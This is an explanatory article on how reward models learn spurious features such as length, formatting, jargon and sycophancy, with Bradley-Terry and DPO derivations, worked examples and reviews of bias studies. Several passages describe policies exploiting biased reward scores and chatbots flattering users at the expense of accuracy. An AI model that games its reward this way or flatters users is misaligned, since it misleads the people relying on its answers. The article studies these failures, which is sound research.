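# Spurious features in reward models and how correcting one bias can produce another

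## How reward models are trained and what makes a feature spurious

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers train one on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among the chatbot's answers. The score only approximates quality. Preferred answers are often longer, tidier in layout, more confident in tone or more sycophantic (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and a reward model can learn to give higher scores for those features themselves. Researchers have proposed many corrections, usually aimed at one feature at a time, but a chatbot trained on the corrected scores may start to exploit a different feature.

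*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for reward models, gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. In the first, which is correct, the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The third keeps the error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a publicly available reward model, scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01 and the added clause raised it by 0.19, so the longest answer scored highest despite being wrong.

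### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of prompts, pairs of answers, and a record of which answer a person or another AI model preferred. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, Lambert describes how labellers talk with a chatbot, read two candidate replies side by side and mark their choice, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-step scale but kept only the winner for training, so narrow and obvious preferences were recorded in the same way. Other datasets start from ratings. UltraFeedback, for instance, pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one picked at random. Neither kind of record has to include a reason for the choice. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

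To turn wins and losses into scores, developers typically use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Giving each answer one number presupposes fairly orderly preferences. Real ones are messier. They drift while people label, depend on framing, sometimes run in circles and cover several qualities at once, all of which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists as ways in which the theory behind a single score fails to hold. Developers fit the single score anyway. They usually take a language model, add one layer that outputs a number, and adjust the network to make this loss as small as possible on average over the data:

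loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a labeller picked the short correct answer about the cat over the long wrong one, and the scores above are Bradley-Terry scores. The correct answer's score minus the wrong one's is 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18. The model therefore gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(−0.18), about 0.455, and the loss is −log 0.455, about 0.79. The loss would be 0.69 if the gap were zero and 0.13 if the correct answer led by two points. The gradient that widens the gap has size one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.545 here and 0.12 when the correct answer leads by two points. The loss depends only on the size and sign of the gap, so training can widen the correct answer's lead by putting more weight on correct physics or less weight on trailing clauses.

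### Two uses of the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score becomes the target of a second round of training. The policy, which is the language model that writes the answers, produces replies, receives their scores and changes so as to score higher. With no restraint it could drift to whatever text happens to score best, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which this training started. For each prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

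(average of r(x, y) over answers y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved. It is the average, over the answers that π writes, of the log of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible policy in a few lines. Put both terms under one average, and the objective turns into −β times the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a constant that π cannot affect. A divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The optimum is therefore that distribution:

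π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the cat answers, the odds of the long wrong one against the short right one grow by a factor of exp(0.18/β). That factor is about six with β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, and about 8,100 with β = 0.02. A real training run only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a small error in the score can become a large change in behaviour. The policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still lead to different policies.

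Best-of-N selection needs no further training. The developer draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Only the ranking matters, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 3. If one answer in ten belongs to a type that outscores everything else, sixteen draws have a 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, chance of including at least one, and the selection then returns an answer of that type. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence between the selected output and the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, about 1.8 for sixteen draws. Earlier papers had treated that bound as the exact value.

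The two uses are closely related. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a version that picks a response at random, weighted by the exponential of its reward, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the output approaches the same exponential form as the KL optimum, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Best-of-N can thus give a rough preview of what policy training would favour, using little compute.

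Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this formula, does without a separate reward model. Since the optimum ties policy and reward together, one can solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, and training adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the recorded choices. The policy's implicit reward for an answer is β times the log of the factor by which training has raised that answer's probability. If training triples the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between their implicit rewards at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 6, or about 0.18.

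DPO learns from the same sort of comparisons, so it can learn the same spurious features. The comparisons may also be built from a reward model's scores, in which case any bias in the scores passes into the training pairs. For example, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used reward models to score five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

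### Spurious and partly informative features

An answer's true reward is how good the answer actually is. A feature is any measurable property of an answer, such as its word count or its number of exclamation marks. A feature is spurious if changing it, while the answer's other properties stay fixed, does not change the true reward. Exclamation marks are spurious, for example, because a correct explanation of photosynthesis gets no better by opening with "Sure!". A reward model's reliance on a feature is how much its score changes when only that feature changes. A reward model is biased if it relies on a spurious feature.

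*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical test for whether a feature is spurious. In a fixed collection of prompts and answers, a feature is spurious if average true reward does not vary with it among answers to the same prompt that match on every other measured feature. The result can therefore change with the collection and with which other features are measured. The underlying causal idea is that the feature has no direct effect on true reward, which preference data alone cannot fully establish.

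Holding everything else fixed is difficult because the labeller saw only the answer as it was written. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat this as a causal inference problem, asking what the labeller would have chosen if the answer had been, for example, more concise. One way around the problem is to write the missing versions. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and incorrect answer in a short style, a detailed plain-text style, and a detailed style with Markdown, the markup used for bold type and bullet lists. They then paired every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one, giving nine pairs per prompt. Pairs are Easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style and Hard if the incorrect answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or Markdown does well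 on Easy pairs and poorly on Hard ones, while one that scores by content does well on both.

Even these rewrites change content as well as style, because the researchers had GPT-4o make the short versions by summarising, which removes information. In the chat portion of the test, the average correct answer shrinks from 351 tokens (word pieces) to 40.

Length is a difficult case because adding words nearly always means adding content, which is sometimes worth having. Two more steps may make a set of instructions usable, whereas another paragraph after a plain fact may add nothing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that complete answers often require elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare in the data. They also sketch a case where the ideal conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing. No single penalty per word could be right for both.

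Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard example of a partly informative feature. It contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, but it also goes along with hedging, sycophancy and padding. Their two-way classification generally counts length among the features that matter. It therefore doesn't count a policy's drift toward longer answers as a move to a spurious feature, and will miss some real failures. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model it covers, and some of these favour short answers.

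### What comparisons leave open

Shinoda and colleagues give a second example of a long wrong answer beating a short correct one. FsfairX, another reward model, gave −3.03 to a well-formatted but false account of why leaves change colour in autumn and −3.05 to a short true one. The absolute scores mean nothing by themselves, because comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift per prompt. Adding any amount C(x) to the score of every answer to a prompt x leaves the gaps between scores, and therefore the Bradley-Terry loss, unchanged.

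This shift is harmless in policy training because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, it cancels against Z(x) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It causes problems when combining several reward models, because the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless while each model has its own shifts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

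A more damaging gap comes from comparisons that nobody collected. If the better answer in every pair leads by one unit of quality and one unit of length, and the model scores answers as a × quality + b × length, the loss depends only on a + b. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 then fits exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1, however many such pairs the developer adds. The two models score a long, empty answer differently, and policy training with the second pushes toward such answers. In real data, some good answers are short, and enough of them make it possible to distinguish the two explanations, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that reliable estimates require large amounts of data when features are strongly correlated.

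Suppose a developer notices that the reward model relies on length and subtracts the effect of length from the score. Policy training still favours whatever scores well, and the corrected score may still reward confidence or flattery. One of several possible outcomes is bias substitution, in which the correction reduces the bias it targeted, but the policy shifts along another spurious feature and true reward does not rise. Lamparth and colleagues named the reward-model case "reward bias substitution" in May 2026, and they cite earlier papers that had encountered it without naming it.

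## Surface features in preference data

Chosen answers tend to differ from rejected ones in length, layout and tone, and researchers can count these differences before training a reward model. A feature may be more common in chosen answers because raters like it, or because it accompanies better content, as length sometimes does. The people who assembled the data may also have linked it to chosen answers by accident, for instance by taking most of the bulleted answers from a stronger chatbot. The right correction depends on the cause, which can't be identified from the correlation alone.

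### Five features, judged by people and by models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad statements instead of a few specific ones). They wanted pairs of answers that differed in one of these features and little else, but a rewrite can change more than its target, as the short versions in *RM-Bench* did. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both sides would carry whatever traces rewriting leaves.

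People judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with three votes per pair. Paid raters judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness, where the questions were about language-processing research. Four reward models then scored the same kind of pairs. The models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For the jargon-heavy answer, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. The models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The models favored the sycophantic answer less often than people did.

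Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model. The instruction for creating the length pairs was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were padding by design. The human figure is therefore weak evidence of how people judge extra length that adds substance. The votes were also close, since the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for length implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six, leaving aside ties and three-way splits.

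### Where the gap could come from

All four reward models were trained on Skywork-Reward, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of these and found that structure coincided with the chosen answer 65.5% of the time and jargon 54.4%. They call the chosen answers "human-chosen" and suggest that the models amplified slight leanings in the data.

Other models produced most of the preference labels in the collection described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%). It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the pair. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504. The paper lists the remaining 17% as human-labelled, but nearly half of these follow a rule under which a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and loses if it is benign.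 Only 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total, are based on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were.

The gap between −0.12 and +0.36 is good evidence that these reward models rely on length, jargon and vagueness more than the people in the experiment did. It is much weaker evidence that the bias came from human labellers, because ArmoRM may have supplied some of it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave ArmoRM 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for bold type, and the bold version won 98% of the time. A reward model trained on ArmoRM's labels can learn that preference even if no person had it.

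These biases may also have causes other than the preference data. Reward models start out as language models, which may favour some styles before they are trained on any comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and these general chatbots favoured the altered answers too. People may also react differently to a feature once an experiment isolates it. Jargon was weakly correlated with the chosen answer in the training data, but raters mostly rejected it when it was nearly the only difference between two answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced several of the biases by fine-tuning on new pairs, which shows that data can shift them but not how they arose.

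### Human raters and model raters

Because models now supply so many of the labels, it matters whether they share people's biases. Zhang and colleagues counted format features in several datasets. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, making the winners 20% longer. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the winners were 36% longer. People and GPT-4 both favoured bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

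What the rater is asked to judge also matters. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, but it gave separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The length gap in that dataset is only 13%, and the preferred responses contain slightly fewer exclamation marks than the rejected ones.

These datasets contain different answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rater. MultiPref can, because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of its pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each group's choices in 10,000 pairs were associated with various traits. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is the agreement beyond chance between the raters' choices and the answers showing more of the trait, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait differs.

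| The chosen answer... | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all leaned the same way. The experts leaned least and GPT-4 Turbo most, although the non-experts nearly matched the model on verbosity. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the model follows simpler rules of thumb than people do. Some of the difference could also be noise, because each human column pools many people whose disagreements pull the scores toward zero.

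Smaller studies have found wider gaps. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. They agreed with one another 53% of the time, little better than chance, while four of the five model judges picked Markdown almost every time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, and the model judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but sentence length can't fully explain its preference, because it also chose DeepSeek's reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs where sentence length barely differed.

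More recent LLM judges also have biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash relabel 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. All three models tended to prefer answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people tended to prefer flexibility and openness to uncertainty. On Reddit questions about academic life, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal replies than Reddit's users did. It also picked answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did, partly because it favoured refusals more.

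Human raters can be more influenced by surface features than model raters are. In 500 comparisons of data-science reports for *DSArena* (2026), human users gave more weight to visual presentation, while model judges gave more to statistical justification. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that the differences between human and model judges vary with the data. In some cases, model judges had undesirable biases about response length or citation year, and in others, citations influenced human and model judges similarly. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore remove one bias and introduce another.

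### Raters' leanings and real quality

People tend to reward agreement and assertiveness when they compare answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive of which answer won. When they tested well-written answers that either corrected a user's mistake or confirmed it, people and preference models tended to choose the truthful answer, but not reliably. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that raters sometimes favour assertive answers over truthful ones.

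In those cases, one answer is more truthful and the other has the more appealing manner, so choosing the second is fairly clear evidence that the rater favors manner. Ordinary data are harder to interpret. In Chatbot Arena votes, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues found strengths of 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements. If chatbots are more confident when they are right, we can't tell from these separate scores whether voters favored confidence or correctness.

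The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose structured answers even though the rewriting was meant to leave the content unchanged, which suggests that they like lists themselves. But a list can also make an answer easier to follow, which benefits the reader. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, estimate that 18% of raters in one dataset prefer paragraphs, although raters as a whole strongly favour bullet points.

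Prolific, a company that recruits paid raters, has published more favorable figures about them. In its data, substance outweighed surface features by about 2.5 to 1, and raters did not favor answers for being longer. They did still reward sycophancy, but pooling everyone's preferences made this effect look more than twice as large as the company believes it is. Prolific has a commercial interest in the quality of human ratings, but its result on length is consistent with the padding experiment, in which people preferred the shorter version.

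### Different datasets favour different features

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, whereas Movva and colleagues used an algorithm to find features in seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. For each dataset, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input using only a few active features at a time, learned 32 recurring kinds of difference. A language model then described each kind in words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's predicted chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

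With an average of four active features per pair, this simple description achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's predictive gain over chance. Preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting appeared across the datasets, but most others were specific to one dataset. In Chatbot Arena, Markdown raised the predicted win rate by 19 points and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, answering a violent or illegal request lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, and the opposite preferences may cancel out or have unintended effects.

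Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) found a similar split by another method in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They had a language model propose short rules that might explain people's choices, then checked how often each rule picked the recorded winner in the pairs where it applied. A rule favouring neutrality over information was right 58.0% of the time in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested topics with raters from many countries. In Chatbot Arena it was right 40.8% of the time, which means people usually chose the answer the rule did not favour. The rule applied to 46.2% of pairs in PRISM and 10.2% in Chatbot Arena. By contrast, a rule favouring overly long answers was right about 57% of the time in both datasets and applied to nearly every pair.

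Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can't establish whether raters had the rule in mind. Neutrality may also be part of what makes an answer good in PRISM, since many of the questions concern subjects like abortion and religion. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's raters marked down definitive opinions by 8 points and refusals to express any opinion on controversial topics by 14. A reward model that learned only "be neutral" would miss the raters' dislike of these refusals.

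### Accidents of collection

Raters can express preferences only about differences between the answers they see. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models sampled independently, and Movva and colleagues found that these answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment gave its raters the same instructions but used one model to write four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these answers differ more in topic and less in style than PRISM's.

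That design had a side effect in Community Alignment, where an emphasis on sustainability lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize an emphasis on sustainability even where it is relevant.

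Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which properties of preference pairs were associated with memorization in reward models. They trained the same small model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, with each pair in 20 of them. They counted a pair as memorized if models trained on it gave its recorded winner a much higher probability than models trained without it.

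In PRISM, one of the strongest surface features was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward model isn't given the chatbot's name, but it can identify the chatbot's style. It learned to predict that certain chatbots would win and memorized the cases where they lost. This prediction is partly justified, because people did prefer those chatbots on average, but it makes an answer's score depend on which chatbot wrote it.

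Community Alignment has only one chatbot, and there the reward models' performance varied with the user. They did notably worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in their English or choice of topics, and attribute the effect to how the dataset's makers had recruited them. Since the group and the wave are nearly the same people, the effects of education and recruitment are hard to separate, and the analysis shows only associations.

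A small imbalance in preference data can be enough to bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They then mixed in small batches of pairs in which the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected one was the same answer without it. With no such pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. A batch of 0.14% raised that to 71.5%, and 0.7%, at most about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. The answers in each added pair differed only in format, so an accidental imbalance of the same size in ordinary data would probably have less effect. The 57.5% shows that the reward model leaned toward bold type without having seen any in its comparisons. It may have got this from Llama 3, the language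 model it started from, which already used bold type heavily.

Data collected to remove one bias can accidentally strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues also tested FsfairX before and after other researchers fine-tuned it on pairs meant to counter several biases, though not formatting bias. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

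## How training gives weight to a spurious feature

Chosen answers may be longer only because they are better, and training could in principle put all the weight on quality, so counting how often the chosen answer is longer does not show how much a reward model will reward length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that training settles on in a simplified model, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. It concludes that spurious features almost always receive some weight, even with unlimited data. The algebra is sound, but the exceptions the paper sets aside include the important case of raters who judge by quality alone.

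### From feature differences to weights

Describe each answer by a list of numbers φ, such as its quality, its length and its amount of formatting, and let its score be θ·φ, the sum of each feature times its weight. The weight on length is then the model's reliance on length. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's to get the difference Δφ. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair becomes

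loss = −log σ(β θ·Δφ)

An ordinary reward model has β = 1. In DPO, β is the strength of the KL penalty and θ is the change from the reference policy's weights, so one derivation covers both methods. Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

The gradient of the loss for one pair is −β[1 − σ(β θ·Δφ)]Δφ. At the start θ is zero, so the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen and the bracket equals ½. Averaged over the data, the gradient is −(β/2)μ, where μ is the mean of Δφ. The first step of training therefore changes each weight in proportion to that feature's mean difference between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers are longer on average, length gains weight in this first step, regardless of why they are longer.

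The bracket then shrinks for pairs that the model already predicts well. While the margins z = β θ·Δφ stay small, 1 − σ(z) is close to ½ − z/4, and substituting this gives

average gradient ≈ −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ

Here Σ is the second-moment matrix of the differences. Its entry for length and quality, for example, is the average of the length difference times the quality difference. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero:

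Σθ = (2/β)μ

The approximation to σ is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. For larger margins, Moya and colleagues multiply all the weights by a common factor, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

For a worked example, take β = 1 and scale quality, length and formatting so that each has a mean squared difference of 1. Let the second moments be 0.3 for quality and length, 0.2 for quality and formatting, and 0.5 for length and formatting. If the mean differences are 0.114, 0.075 and 0.05, the equations are

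1.0 θ_Q + 0.3 θ_L + 0.2 θ_F = 0.228

0.3 θ_Q + 1.0 θ_L + 0.5 θ_F = 0.150

0.2 θ_Q + 0.5 θ_L + 1.0 θ_F = 0.100

The solution's weights are 0.20 for quality, 0.08 for length and 0.02 for formatting. One extra unit of length raises the score as much as 0.4 units of quality. After the first step, formatting's weight is 44% of quality's, because that is the ratio of their mean differences. It ends at 10% because most of formatting's apparent advantage comes from its overlap with length and quality.

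### Mean bias and leakage

The case of one quality feature and one spurious feature is easier to read. If both have a second moment of 1 and their cross-moment is ρ, the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues call the part that depends on μ_s "mean spurious bias" and the part that depends on ρμ_q "correlation leakage". Their theorem assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others. Under that assumption, if μ_s or ρ is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only for a set of values of μ and Σ with zero volume.

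The leakage term has a minus sign, so it reduces the weight on length when length and quality are positively correlated. The name is misleading because it suggests that some of quality's weight spills over onto length. In the three-feature example, mean bias contributes +0.147 to the length weight and leakage contributes −0.067, which leaves 0.08. For formatting, the contributions are +0.037 and −0.017.

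Leakage alone can also give length a weight. If Σ stays the same but chosen answers lead by 0.10 in quality and by nothing in length or formatting, the weight on length is −0.059, so the model penalizes long answers. Better answers tend to be longer, so if chosen answers are the same length on average as rejected ones, long answers must be losing more often than their quality would suggest.

### When the two channels cancel

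The spurious weight is zero when μ_s = ρμ_q. Certain raters produce this equality systematically, although the proof treats it as a coincidence that can be ignored.

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 0.20 on quality and none on length or formatting. If one answer is d units higher in quality than another, its chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by about 0.10 × d. The mean difference in any feature between chosen and rejected answers is therefore about 0.10 times that feature's second moment with quality, which gives 0.10 for quality, 0.03 for length and 0.02 for formatting. Chosen answers are longer and more heavily formatted on average, but the solution gives neither feature any weight.

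| Feature | Mean difference, first example | Weight | Mean difference, quality-only raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.114 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Length | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Formatting | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

This cancellation also occurs when margins are large, because logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the true weights whenever a logistic model with the same features generated the labels. The first example meets this condition, since Bradley-Terry raters with weights of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 would produce its mean differences.

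Moya and colleagues assume that changing only a spurious feature would not change people's preferences. If those preferences also follow Bradley-Terry and the model can observe quality fully, the data fall exactly into the exception. They correctly note that their theory does not need Bradley-Terry raters, because it depends only on the statistics of the differences. But the exception has "zero volume" when μ and Σ vary freely, and when raters judge by quality, μ and Σ depend on each other.

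Even with these raters, length temporarily gets some weight. The first step raises its weight because the mean difference in length is 0.03. With small gradient steps, the weight climbs to about 0.02 and then falls back toward zero as the weight on quality grows, so stopping early would leave some reliance on length. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues with raters of this kind, the spurious weights overshot, then drifted downward, and were still above the formula's prediction after 15,000 steps. They attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation, though slow convergence toward zero would look similar.

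### What breaks the cancellation

Biased raters are the simplest cause. If raters give length a weight of 0.08, a well-fitted reward model learns about the same weight, and improving the fit only brings its weight closer to 0.08.

The bias can also make the model ignore quality altogether. In a discussion of the result, one commenter imagined labels based on how good an answer looks after a brief evaluation, where that impression has a correlation of 0.8 with real quality. If the model can observe both, it predicts the labels best by using the impression and ignoring quality.

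Reward models also have to infer quality from text, which is harder than counting words or spotting bullet points. If the raters still judge only quality, but the model receives a noisy measure of it in which noise adds as much to the mean squared difference as quality does, the first diagonal entry of Σ rises from 1 to 2 and the mean differences stay the same. The weights become 0.095 for quality, 0.028 for length and 0.007 for formatting. The model gives weight to length, even though the raters are unbiased, because length carries information about quality that the noisy measure lacks.

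The assumed link between quality and choices can also be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls Bradley-Terry a local approximation to a complex feedback process. For example, raters might notice which answer is better but not by how much, and pick it 60% of the time. Suppose the better answer leads by one unit of quality in half the pairs and by three units in the rest, and is always one unit longer. On average, chosen answers then exceed rejected ones by 0.4 units in quality and 0.2 in length, and the formula gives quality no weight and length a weight of 0.4. Length fits the raters' choices better because the better answer's chance of winning stays at 60%, as its length lead stays at one unit, even when its quality lead triples. The raters never considered length.

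This failure depends on the shape of the relationship between length and quality. If labels depend only on quality, and the average length difference is a fixed multiple of the quality difference, the formula gives length zero weight even when the link function is wrong.

Finally, the theorem does not cover cases where the comparisons determine only the sum of two weights, as in the earlier case of matching leads in quality and length. Moya and colleagues give an example with true weights of 0.1 on a quality feature and zero on a spurious one. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.05.

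### Do clean labels help?

In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about their paper, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write that training gives weight to spurious features even if the preference data contain no misspecified labels, that is, even if the recorded winner is never the worse answer.

With many datasets, training on clean labels still gives weight to length, because clean labels remove rater bias but not the other causes. In the example with quality leads of one and three units, gradient descent would put weight on length even if the better answer won every time, because every winner is also longer. But when length differences are on average proportional to quality differences, clean labels leave the formula's weight on length at zero.

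In their most realistic test, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with DPO on 5,000 pairs of invented hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better, and the labels were clean, meaning that the better hotel was always labeled as preferred. Seven other attributes, including street number, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on the formula's result but correlated with it at about 0.99 in the training data.

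The model chose correctly on 92% of new pairs with the same correlations. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed the correlations and to 64% when they reversed them. Since 64% is still above chance, the model had learned something about hotel quality, but it also relied heavily on irrelevant details.

This is good evidence that correct labels are not enough in practice, but it does not show which cause was responsible. The model had to combine price, distance and a traveller's needs from a prose description, while seven simpler attributes nearly always pointed to the same hotel. It also made only one pass through the data, so training may have ended before it corrected some of its early reliance on those attributes.

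A second experiment used a small neural network and deliberately made quality harder to observe. A hidden quality variable determined which item was better. The network's inputs mixed ten quality features, each with a noise level of 1.0, with several spurious ones, including a shortcut that tracked quality with a noise level of only 0.15. The shortcut was therefore the better guide to quality on the training data. When Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy fell to about 25%, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

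Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the algebra. In a linear model, accuracy after reversing the spurious features levelled off just below chance, although the listed settings use Bradley-Terry labels that depend only on quality. With those labels and full access to the quality features, the spurious weights should approach zero, so the reversal should do little harm. The settings also cap the total size of the weights, which could leave some reliance on the spurious features, but the cap alone could not push accuracy below chance if the features are Gaussian and each spurious feature tracks one quality feature. The same appendix describes synthetic raters who respond to differences in both quality and spurious features. If the experiment used those raters, its labels were biased by the spurious features.

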